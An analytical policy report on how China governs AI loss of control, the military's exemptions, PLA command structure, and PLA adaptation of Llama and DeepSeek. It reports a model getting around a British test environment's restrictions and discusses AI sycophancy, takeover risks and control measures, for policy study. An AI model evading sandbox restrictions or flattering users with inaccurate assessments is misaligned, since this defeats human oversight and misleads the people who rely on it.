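Chinese officials and experts have written about AI escaping human control, but mostly in separate documents with less legal force. An early example is the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, released in September 2024 by TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI under the CAC's guidance. The framework describes a future risk of AI acquiring outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and "attempting to seize control from humans."

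TC260 listed this risk last among its ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order, and its two proposed remedies for ethical risks barely addressed it. The first was to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination. The second was to give AI in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, effective emergency controls. These would help if a power company's AI misbehaved, but TC260 did not explain how to stop an AI that was trying to evade them.

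Framework 2.0, the September 2025 revision, went further. It states that AI could make a sudden leap in intelligence and then seek power, and it adds a principle of preventing loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to a new appendix that puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI. The appendix calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

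The drafters also wanted developers to test regularly whether a model might get out of control. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reproduces this passage in English and Chinese. In the English text, developers "will be required" to run the tests, while in the Chinese they simply run them. The difference has no legal effect, because neither version of the framework is binding. The official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls Framework 2.0 a "technical document."

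"Loss of control" also has several meanings in these texts. TC260 uses the same Chinese word, *shikong*, when a terrorist learns from an AI how to make a chemical weapon, even though the AI may be obeying its user perfectly. Li Qiang, who wrote the Tsinghua glossary, directs a military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. He found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI, so he proposed one. Under his definition, an AI is out of control if either it does not pursue the goals people intended or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. This is broader than the meaning used here, since it includes a drone that attacks the wrong truck even if its operator can switch it off a second later.

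Li also suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state controls an armed group. A state has *overall control* if it helps organize or plan the group's military actions as well as paying, training or equipping it. It has *effective control* of a particular act only if it gave direct orders for that act. Li writes that both tests could apply to AI systems by analogy. The choice of test would matter after an accident. A navy that planned an underwater drone's patrol would have overall control of the drone, but if the drone rammed a ship without an order, the navy would not have had effective control of the ramming. Li's paper is scholarship and has no legal force, but it is at least evidence that a Chinese specialist in military law has read the civilian framework and thought about what control would mean.

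In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* has the full text in English. Developers are to separate three kinds of decisions: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorization, and those the agent may make alone. The user keeps "ultimate decision-making authority" even over what the agent does alone. The guidelines also call for tools to detect, block and recover from improper behavior, and describe loss of operational control as a danger.

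*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, slightly overstates the guidelines' force by describing them as requiring these things. The guidelines have no penalties or effective date, and many of their clauses tell officials and companies to study, explore or develop something. They have more force than the frameworks because three powerful agencies issued them and because they provide for filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors. But regulators would have to impose those measures under existing laws and standards.

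The guidelines also promote agents in 19 areas, from farming to the courts, as part of a plan for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. Geopolitechs calls this approach "deploy first, govern along the way." It reports that many Chinese experts find Western scenarios of runaway agents unrealistic, because people can always limit an agent's computing power, money and permissions or shut it down. These experts may be too confident, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment in August.

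Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, two months after the guidelines. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control." The speech is not law, but Chinese regulators treat such remarks as instructions. When the CAC explained its agent guidelines to the press, it cited an earlier speech in which Xi had asked the Politburo for the same kinds of measures. China has no general AI law yet, though a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August that the government was speeding up research on one.

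The binding rules for Chinese developers mostly cover what a model writes, while the rules on keeping it under human control are mostly advisory. A company could in principle register a model without anyone having tested whether it would resist being shut down.

### The military exemptions

Article 2 of the 2023 measures limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. A separate military exemption is unnecessary because neither a program that proposes targets to a PLA commander nor a tool that sorts intercepted messages for the Ministry of State Security is offered to the public. A company that builds either one does not have to put it through the CAC's tests, so the registry contains no information about such systems.

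The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, leaves measures for protecting military data to the Central Military Commission, which must write them "in accordance with this Law" (Article 54, in the English text on the Cyber Policy Portal). Under Article 53, the state secrets law applies to any data processing that involves state secrets, which would cover much of what a military AI handles. The military is therefore subject to data rules, but its own leadership writes many of them. These rules are about protecting data, so an officer could follow them and still let an AI choose targets by itself.

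The agent guidelines have a similar limit. They cover some coercive work of the state, including the courts and public safety, where the CAC and other regulators may decide which uses to permit. But defense is not among the 19 areas, and none of the three agencies that issued the guidelines commands the PLA. The principle that the user must have the final decision would apply easily on a battlefield, with the commander as the user, but only the Central Military Commission could make it an order.

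Chinese diplomats talk about restraint in military AI. In September 2026, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. Such statements are useful to anyone negotiating with Beijing, but they do not set rules for what PLA officers may do.

### What a military system inherits

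A military system can still carry traces of the civilian rules if its builders start from a civilian model. But if a PLA cyber unit downloaded a registered Chinese model and ran it on a closed network, the unit would not get many of the required safeguards, because they belong to the company's public service. These include the staff who monitor the chatbot, the keyword filter on users' questions and the rule that suspends people who keep asking for illegal content.

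The unit does inherit the model's training. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw answers, before any filter, so developers have to train acceptable political behavior into the model itself. This hardly matters if the unit wants to find flaws in the software of a foreign power grid. But if a commander asks how people in Taiwan would react to a blockade, a model that refuses or repeats the party's view of Taiwanese opinion gives him worse advice than an uncensored one would, without restraining what he does.

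The unit could probably train away many of the model's refusals, since outsiders can do this cheaply with public models. Restoring knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data would take more work, because the unit would have to find that material and train the model on it.

Little in the binding rules would remove capabilities that a military wants. The 31 risks do not include hacking skill or knowledge of weapons. The frameworks do recommend keeping sensitive data on missiles and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training data. A model trained this way would be less useful to a missile designer, but the PLA has its own missile data and could add it later.

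For the PLA, a civilian model's flaws may be a bigger problem than its limits. TC260 warned in 2024 that when developers build on a base model, its security flaws pass to the new system. The rule on backdoors may help a little if civilian developers take it seriously. But registration does not include a test for loss of control, so it gives a commander almost no assurance that a model will stay within its orders, and the PLA would have to test that itself.

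### Why a Chinese supplier cannot easily refuse

An American supplier can try to limit what the military does with its model, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Such limits are much weaker in China. Remler cites the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges all organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts," and a cybersecurity law that requires cooperation with the security services. China also has a policy of military-civil fusion, a national priority since 2017, which aims to remove barriers between civilian innovation and military use. Remler concludes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to refuse when the party asks.

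If he is right, a Chinese company's terms of use are no guide to what the state may do with the company's models. Suppose an intelligence officer asks a company for a version of its model that writes convincing phishing emails. The company could not safely refuse, even if its engineers disliked the request and its public chatbot refused to write such emails for anyone else.

The duty to assist does not guarantee good assistance. Remler himself notes that practical obstacles slow the military's adoption of civilian technology, and a reluctant company could also work slowly or send its weaker engineers. The duty widens the range of actions permitted to the resulting AI by removing a private company's veto, but it does not make the AI more or less obedient. The government is left to decide whether to set its own limits.

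### What Beijing means by safety

Remler argues that Chinese AI governance is "not about safety in the Western sense" but is an instrument of political control, meant to make AI reinforce the party's authority and stay open to the state's oversight. The registration tests support his view, since they include detailed requirements for questions about subversion but none for an AI that copies itself to another computer.

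Sheehan and Singer accept much of this. They find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they expect it to remain so. But they think the frameworks also show growing concern about large-scale dangers. They think TC260 wrote about loss of control mainly for a domestic audience, even though it published official English versions of both frameworks. The CAC released Framework 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and the first version had already led to domestic standards.

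Specialists disagree about Xi's speech as well. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati identifies the speech as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI, but she is not convinced that he means what Western safety researchers mean. "Controllable" has long been a common word in Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested an even broader meaning, the preservation of human judgment and power.

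Xiaomeng Lu, in the same forum, attributes the new tone to China's progress. While Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are near the frontier, China has more reason to show the world it takes the danger seriously. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that the requirements on the underlying models are still modest.

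These readings can be reconciled. A party that tolerates no independent center of power has reason to fear an AI that acts on its own, and Sheehan and Singer observe that for the party, an AI that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. That fear can be sincere even if the motive is selfish. The state Remler describes wants AI to remain visible and subject to oversight, so it does care about controlling AI. But his argument undermines the hope that Chinese "AI safety" will protect people from the Chinese state, because a surveillance system that follows every order from the police could meet the party's idea of safety.

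A requirement that developers test for loss of control before registration would be the best evidence of how seriously Beijing takes the risk. TC260 can move quickly. It published a draft plan for standards four months after the first framework, and it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks ten days after the second framework. Under the present exemptions, a new registration test would not apply to a system built only for the PLA. It would affect the military indirectly, through the military's use of civilian models that had passed the test.

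## Party control and command in the Chinese military

China's civilian AI rules don't cover the PLA, so any limit on what its AI may do without human approval has to come from how the party commands the military. The party deliberately slows military decisions and limits its trust in individual officers. It makes brigade commanders share authority with political officers, so it seems unlikely to hand that authority to a program. But a leader who distrusts his officers this much may also see AI as a way to rely on fewer of them.

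### How an order reaches a brigade

Xi commands the PLA through what the party calls the Chairman Responsibility System. It puts the chairman of the Central Military Commission personally in charge of all the commission's work, whereas under earlier leaders the vice chairmen had considerable authority of their own. Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* traces how Xi has built the system since 2012 through inspection tours, study campaigns and dozens of regulations. The commission's work rules are not public, but a Chinese journal article quotes them as requiring the chairman's approval for "troop operations and command," senior appointments and the development of major weapons. He also signs every official document in the commission's name, approves the agendas of its main meetings and decides whether its other members may leave Beijing to inspect troops. Under these rules, the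 military should need Xi's approval to develop a major autonomous weapon.

Xi, who is also commander-in-chief of the commission's joint operations center, sends an operational order to one of five regional theater commands, which passes it down to group armies and brigades. He abolished four general departments that used to stand in between and whose chiefs did not always respond to the center. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* explains that the same reforms took the service branches, such as the navy and the air force, out of the operational chain and left them mainly to plan, train and equip their forces.

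A U.S. Army study, T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), describes how the party exercises control within ground force units. From the company upward, every commander has a political officer of equal authority, called a political commissar in brigades and larger units. The unit's party committee makes major decisions by vote, and both officers are supposed to accept the result. The political officer is the committee's secretary, and the commander is the deputy secretary. The staff drafts a battle plan, the committee reviews it, the political officer approves it for the party, and the commander gives final approval. The commander then runs the fighting, while the political officer handles morale, discipline, political education and propaganda. In an emergency, either officer may decide alone but must bring the decision to the committee afterward.

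The political officer reports on the commander's loyalty and answers to the political officer at the next level up. According to T2COM's study, the political officer has no specific input into the commander's evaluation. Yuhan Lim, a major in the Singapore Army, disagrees in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (2026), writing that the political officer gives the commander's superior his view of the commander's performance. In either case, a commander who ignores his political officer risks his career.

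Political officers are soldiers, and many began on the command track. When Chinese and Vietnamese ships fought at Johnson South Reef in 1988, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* replaced its captain and led the operation. This military background makes commissars more useful in battle but may make them less effective supervisors. Singapore's East Asian Institute (2023) argues that the political work system is too much a part of the PLA to supervise it effectively. Xi seems to have seen the same problem, because his reforms separated the supervisory agencies from the political work system.

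American doctrine assumes nearly the opposite. Under *mission command*, a superior tells subordinates what he wants to achieve and trusts them to work out how, and one commander is responsible for everything the unit does. Lawyers, chaplains and senior sergeants advise him, but none of them shares his authority.

### Where a fast system would strain it

Suppose a coastal brigade receives a swarm of drones that can find and attack enemy landing craft without human approval. The party committee can meet the day before an operation and decide where the swarm may fly, what it may attack and when it must return. So far, the swarm may suit the PLA better than a bold young lieutenant would, since nobody wants it to improvise.

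Problems arise when something happens that the committee did not foresee. For example, a civilian ferry might enter the area and the swarm might classify it as a troop carrier. The emergency rule lets the commander or the commissar decide alone, but the attack may be over before either looks at a screen. If both look in time and disagree, the swarm receives contradictory orders from two equals, and an engineer must have decided in advance whose order takes precedence. A unit with a single commander would not face that question of loyalty in this form.

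Most of the commissar's methods would also not work on a program. He can teach a soldier, delay his promotion or report him, but he can supervise the swarm only by understanding its training data and tests, or by trusting somebody who does. Asking Beijing for instructions would not help much either. Snape notes that the party's rules on requesting instructions and reporting back can create logjams when lower levels ask too often, and a swarm could generate requests much faster than a headquarters could answer them.

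A different weakness of mission command is that a commander used to trusting his subordinates' judgment may also trust a program whose judgment is poor. Because a PLA committee has to write everything down first, it might well catch a bad instruction that an American captain would have left to the program.

Yuhan Lim defends the Chinese system by noting, fairly, that most military decisions are not urgent and benefit from a second opinion. The strain should therefore be worst where people cannot keep up at all. According to a paper published by the Stanley Center (2020), there will be "flash wars" between intelligent systems once hypersonic weapons and swarms arrive, and in cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum people must already rely on such systems to fight each other.

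Slow committees are also a reason to buy AI. T2COM's study mentions that the PLA Army is looking at AI to streamline its decisions. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) finds the same idea in the 2020 edition of a Chinese National Defense University textbook on strategy, which it reads as treating AI as a way to speed up central decisions rather than delegate them. The article is short and loosely sourced, so it is weak evidence, but its reading fits how Xi has otherwise organized the command.

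### Nuclear weapons

In the always/never problem, China has strongly favored "never", preventing unauthorized use, over "always", ensuring that weapons work when ordered. Cunningham (2020), a political scientist, finds in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* that when Chinese leaders had to choose, they put strict control of their missiles ahead of the missiles' odds of surviving an attack. Regulations from 1967 put the missile force's development, deployments, maneuvers and operations directly under the Central Military Commission. According to The Washington Times (2024), a U.S. Air Force institute concluded in March 2024 that Xi has final launch authority and that the theater commands are probably not in the chain of command for that decision.

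One physical safeguard against an unauthorized nuclear launch is getting weaker. China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, so a rogue officer or a faulty program could not have launched a nuclear strike with the missiles alone. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) now judges that China appears to mount a limited number of warheads on missiles even in peacetime, as National Herald's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI* (2026) reports. Preventing an unauthorized launch of those missiles depends more on codes, procedures and software.

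Chinese specialists have debated how AI would affect this arrangement. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, reviews their writing and finds that they have fairly low trust in AI and want people to stay central. They name four dangers in nuclear command. Algorithms may make errors that nobody can predict or explain. Shorter decision times may lead to miscalculation. Leaders may escalate because they relied on analysis that somebody had tampered with, for instance by contaminating the training data so that the system misidentifies what it detects. Autonomous weapons also bring their own risks.

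The same specialists worry about American AI. If it can find China's mobile launchers and submarines, the United States might be able to destroy them with conventional missiles, and China could no longer be sure of striking back. This fear works against their caution, because a government that expects to lose its launchers early wants faster warning and faster decisions, and AI could provide both. Still, Yuan describes the specialists as fairly calm. They see no clear sign that any nuclear state intends to let AI operate nuclear weapons, and they expect hiding, hardening and spare systems to keep deterrence stable.

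It is hard to find out how much AI China has put into its nuclear command, as Yuan says, and Saalman (2026) reports in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that China has published little about the command system at all. China and the United States have both endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. There is good reason to believe China's endorsement, because a program that could launch nuclear weapons by itself would take away the power the party has guarded most closely since the 1960s.

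AI could still affect the steps before the decision. China plans to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, so its leaders first have to know whether an enemy has attacked. If an early-warning program reported that missiles were ten minutes away, only Xi could order a launch, which would satisfy the rule on human control, but he would have no way to check the warning in time. Three of the four dangers on the Chinese list can arise in this situation.

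### What PLA writers say about autonomy

PLA officers who write about AI seldom say outright what their own army should do. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, explains that recommending policy is reserved for the party, so an officer worried about who would be responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes will summarize Western scholars who share the concern. In a PLA-funded 2021 paper, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology discussed the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons without citing any Chinese publications. Metcalf found no public PLA policy on the subject and only a handful of sources with some authority.

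Those sources raise much the same issues as Western debates. A 2020 article in PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, warned that when a smart weapon fails, its designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors all share the blame, which makes it hard to assign. Specialists at the Academy of Military Science warned that a self-improving AI might enslave humanity and that commercial AI would leak personnel data. In March 2021 PLA Daily printed two opposing views side by side. One writer expected unmanned systems to do nearly all the fighting, with very few human casualties. The other insisted that people must keep the "right to fire" and pointed to civilians killed by American drones. Metcalf takes the publication of both views as a sign that the party had not settled on a position.

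Metcalf concludes that the PLA's overriding problem is reconciling the benefits of autonomous AI with the party's demand for absolute control of the army. An operator who releases an autonomous weapon temporarily gives up control of it, which PLA doctrine at the time did not accept. Metcalf therefore expected the PLA to use AI in the near term to improve what it already had. But he thought it would be surprising if the PLA did not field fully autonomous weapons once it had solved the control problem to its satisfaction, whatever Chinese officials say in public. If he is right, the PLA's restraint depends on the machines being unreliable, and better engineering would remove it.

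*China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) examines a wider set of official, military and academic texts and describes itself as the first systematic mapping of the Chinese debate. It identifies three principles: Chinese writers ground ethics in national sovereignty instead of universal standards, prioritize human control under the party's leadership, and use ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation against national security. The study rejects the idea that Chinese actors do not care about ethics. But only the second principle restrains the AI itself, and it does so by determining who makes decisions. The other two leave the party free to determine what that person may decide.

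In *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, Chen reports that engineers under Jia Chenxing at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang built a "virtual commander" that imitates a human commander's experience, habits of thought and flaws. It has supreme command in large computer war games involving all branches of the PLA, but no authority outside the laboratory, because only the Central Military Commission may mobilize the PLA. Chen also reports that drones and robotic dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and fire. This suggests that the party is much more willing to let machines fire weapons than to let them command.

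PLA writers have also noticed that an obedient AI can give bad advice. In June 2026 an article in PLA Daily warned of AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to give users the answers they want, even if that means endorsing obvious errors. According to Liu's summary in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, the problem arises because developers train models on people's reactions to their answers, and people like to be agreed with. A commander who already favors an attack may then get an assessment that supports it and leaves out the alternatives. The article called this a "severe threat" as generative AI moves into command, intelligence and war-gaming. A sycophantic system defers to its user but is still badly aligned to him, because he needs an accurate assessment.

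### Eight years of the army's newspaper

Jaehwan Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). He selected about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or party control and searched their full text for Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming human authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or the responsibility for it, to a human commander, in words such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop." Neither a person nor a trained classifier sorted the articles one by one.

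| PLA Daily articles that | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirm the human commander's final authority over AI-enabled operations | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Link AI to data quality, training data or similar problems | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times |

Affirmations of human authority kept pace with enthusiasm for AI, mostly because the newspaper printed more about AI. They rose from about 5% of AI articles to about 6%. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the share of those that affirm human authority hardly changed. This position seems more steady than hardening, and Lim shows that it dates from the start of the period, when a 2018 article called the human being the "leading factor" in war.

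The writers defend human command in operational terms, such as commanders, battlefields and chains of command, over 20 times as often as in terms of party control. They mainly argue that a machine cannot bear responsibility for a war. Metcalf found the same pattern in his much smaller sample, where none of the sources on AI ethics mentioned the party.

This seems to conflict with Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, who put party-led control at the center. The conflict may come mostly from method, because keyword counts measure what writers mention, and a PLA officer may see no need to mention that the party is in charge. Metcalf offers this as a possible explanation, and Lim himself warns against reading too much into the ratio, because professional responsibility and party control are not separate in the PLA. He adds that an officer who defends the commander's authority may also be defending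 his profession against political interference.

Lim treats the official newspaper as evidence of a position that the institution has repeatedly endorsed and declined to revise, not of what officers privately think, because nothing appears in it without authorization. The defense ministry takes the same position in public. In March 2026, for example, its spokesman said that all relevant weapons must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). None of these statements is a rule that binds a unit. The keyword method could also count an article describing another country's human-in-the-loop policy as an affirmation.

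### Machines in place of distrusted officers

Xi has been removing commanders unusually fast, even though the articles in PLA Daily describe them as irreplaceable by machines. On January 24, 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who headed its Joint Staff Department. A PLA Daily editorial accused them of "seriously trampling on" the Chairman Responsibility System. By August, only two of the commission's seven seats were filled, by Xi and by Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts were permanently filled.

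In *China's AI Arsenal*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) studied thousands of PLA procurement requests and found growing interest in *decision support systems*, software that gathers information and proposes options to a commander. They write that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that it will not keep up in a fast-moving war. The PLA may therefore "be tempted" to use such systems as alternatives to a weak and inexperienced officer corps.

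The argument is plausible, and it fits the coup-proofing theory that rulers who fear their officers will favor machines. But the article gives no direct evidence of what the leaders think, and a buyer might request software either to help his officers or to do without them. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) makes a more conditional claim that the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyal officers if high-level corruption continues. PLA researchers think a "command brain" is a long way off, and they see political risk, bias, unreliable systems and a shortage of trustworthy data and talent as serious obstacles.

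The first of Jaehwan Lim's two arguments against substitution is that the PLA's own writers reject it. This argument is weaker than it looks because PLA Daily belongs to a commission that Xi chairs, so its line on human command is as much his as the officers'. The line also does not specify which human must decide. If a system collected reports from every brigade, proposed a plan to the joint operations center and sent the approved orders directly back, a human commander would still make the final decision, as the newspaper's writers demand, but several layers of generals would lose most of their authority.

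Lim's second argument is much stronger. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report only what the leader wants to hear, and a decision support system works from what they report. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) had already described subordinates who filter intelligence to suit the leadership, and Lim extends the point to decision support software. The commission acknowledged part of the problem in its disciplinary regulations of late 2025, which warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results."

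In a hypothetical case, a landing needs 700 working amphibious vehicles. Ten brigades have 100 each, and each brigade reports that 90 work when only 60 do. The software adds up the reports, counts 900 working vehicles and reports to Beijing that the landing is feasible, when only 600 vehicles work. Tests for loss of control would not have caught this problem, because the software did what its operators asked.

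Lim's argument applies only to systems that depend on human reporting. A model that identifies ships in satellite images or tracks submarines is much less exposed, because it doesn't use officers' readiness reports. The damage is therefore worst in the planning tools meant to make up for weak commanders, while targeting systems could keep working well.

Lim also searched for signs that the PLA anticipates this problem. PLA Daily has printed some 340 articles on AI and the quality of its data, and the term for data fabrication appeared 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. Yet he found no article connecting false reporting under political pressure to the data that military AI would learn from. Lim recognizes that officers may understand the connection but be unable to publish it. However, he gives too little weight to the possibility that the PLA is working on the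 problem in classified studies.

Xi could counter false reporting in at least two ways. The first is through the Chairman Responsibility System, which already includes reporting rules, inspections and "information services" meant to bring him accurate and timely information. Snape argues that anyone who predicts bad decisions from the purges has to take these into account, though she does not claim that they work. Rules can make officers report more often, but punishment made them dishonest in the first place, so more inspections may only lead them to falsify reports more convincingly. The second way is to collect data directly from equipment instead of asking officers. Engine logs and fuel gauges are harder to falsify than monthly summaries, and an AI that reads such data from every vehicle could catch officers who exaggerate. If the PLA builds such systems, they would weaken Lim's vicious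 circle and give Xi another way to monitor his army.

So central control restrains some uses of AI and encourages others. It works against any system that would take decisions away from Xi, which is why the virtual commander is confined to a laboratory and why an AI with launch authority is so unlikely. It may also slow the spread of useful tools. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, thinks that centralized decision-making could keep the PLA from getting the most out of decision support. A brigade commander who has to refer every decision upward gains little from software that gives him good options quickly. But central control makes AI attractive when it lets Beijing see further down the chain of command, send orders faster and depend less on the people in between.

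Those people do more than pass on orders. A general with combat experience can judge that a machine's plan will not work, and can sometimes tell the chairman so. Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were the last two men at the top of the PLA with much operational experience. In August, seven months after their fall, the Joint Staff Department still had no chief.

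## The models the Chinese military buys and how well they obey

A ruler who wants to depend less on his generals needs software that follows his intentions more faithfully than they do. The PLA's requests to suppliers show what kinds of software it wants. Some requests name commercial models that anyone can download, so outsiders can test the models the PLA is likely to start from and see how well they obey.

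### What the PLA asks suppliers for

In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and an OpenAI model to select the requests from a larger collection, had the model translate them, and then read a large share, consulting the original Chinese. They focused on command, intelligence, communications, hacking and targeting, and left most robots, vehicles and satellites for later papers. They do not count requests by task, because many documents name several tasks or describe them too vaguely. They also do not cite individual documents, and the documents are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their interpretations.

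Some of the requests are for decision support systems that would collect news, social media posts and business data from around the world to predict unrest and political tension. Others are for systems that would help commanders plan operations or coordinate forces. One is for software that could control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests concern finding, identifying and tracking targets, and many of the naval ones would help detect American ships and submarines. A few are for software to assess damage after a strike. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

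Other requests show what the PLA considers acceptable. One was for a deepfake system that would let operators replace faces in videos, with a library of sample video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another, openly advertised, was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, so the PLA evidently permits that kind of deception. It also sought cameras that recognize people wearing masks and a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, perhaps its own personnel. One system would score personnel by the dangerous websites they had registered on, such as gambling and loan sites that could expose them to blackmail. Leaders who doubt their officers' loyalty could find other uses for such a tool.

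Most of the requests have small budgets, and many have deadlines of only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out prototypes and does not expect all of them to succeed. The collection contains no classified documents, so it probably misses many of the systems for which human sign-off matters most.

Some requests set exacting performance standards. One set of cameras had to make fewer than one erroneous capture in 10 million and identify a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97% accuracy. But the study reports no request that a person approve an action before the system takes it, or that a system explain its recommendations. This absence may mean little, because the researchers do not describe looking for such clauses, and most of this software finds and sorts things instead of acting on them. The PLA could also require approval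 in a unit's operating instructions, which would apply to every supplier's product. Some requests are for tools that would help people supervise machines, such as tools to detect backdoors and displays to help operators spot anomalies in network traffic.

CSET has also been studying the PLA's purchases of language models. McFaul and Bresnick described early results in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* in April 2026, while the full study was still in preparation. In documents spanning three years, they found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese companies. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, answer questions, analyze flight paths and compare images. Other requests were for a DeepSeek system to command a group of unmanned vehicles and for the use of DeepSeek in propaganda and "psychological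 attack." A PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling.

McFaul and Bresnick use these examples to argue for tighter export controls, but they acknowledge that public documents cannot show how widely the PLA has adopted such systems. The examples still show that DeepSeek's behavior matters militarily, because a unit that coordinates its drones with a DeepSeek model depends on how well that model follows instructions, unless the unit or its supplier improves it.

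### From Llama to DeepSeek

The PLA began adapting commercial models before DeepSeek became well known. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes how researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences built ChatBIT, a model for military questions and open-source intelligence, on a small version of Llama. The American company Meta lets anyone download Llama models, but its license forbids military use. The ban had no practical effect because Meta cannot take back a model's parameters after publishing them.

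Chinese researchers used several methods to adapt Llama. One, low-rank adaptation, adds small sets of new numbers to a model's existing layers, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole model. In another, researchers train the model on pairs of better and worse answers so that it learns to prefer the better ones. Commercial developers use the same kind of training to teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. A military can use it to teach a model what officers want, because the model learns the preferences of whoever chooses the examples.

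The Academy's researchers reported that ChatBIT beat Vicuna, another model based on Llama, on two common measures of translation and summarization quality. Those measures compare a model's wording with a reference answer and don't test whether it follows orders. In a simulation, engineers at AVIC, the state aircraft maker, had Llama 2 choose the main settings for jamming an enemy radar while a smaller program made rapid adjustments. The combination raised the jamming program's reward score by about 25 to 31%. Recorded Future judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA and China's defense industry have very likely adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work.

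By 2025 much of the interest had moved to DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that specified tools based on DeepSeek's models. These were a small fraction of the notices on a platform that posts about 25,000 a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One was a Shanxi firm that builds its computers mainly around Huawei's chips.

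Much of DeepSeek's appeal is its low cost and independence from American technology. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology claim that its design uses about 40% less energy in training than GPT-4-class models, with equal accuracy. Others think its smaller size would let it run on drones, which could then keep working when an enemy jams their link to headquarters. These researchers also use their papers to argue for adoption, and no outsider has confirmed the results.

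PLA engineers also have complaints. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, too large for small autonomous vehicles. They consider V3 more compact and better suited to such vehicles, although it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable or risky tactical advice, such as "over-aggressive target assignments." However, the full versions of R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters and neither would fit on a small drone, so the experts may have meant smaller derivatives. Defense research institutes also noted that the models' response times fluctuate, that their results are hard to reproduce when the network is under stress, and that the tests used too few samples.

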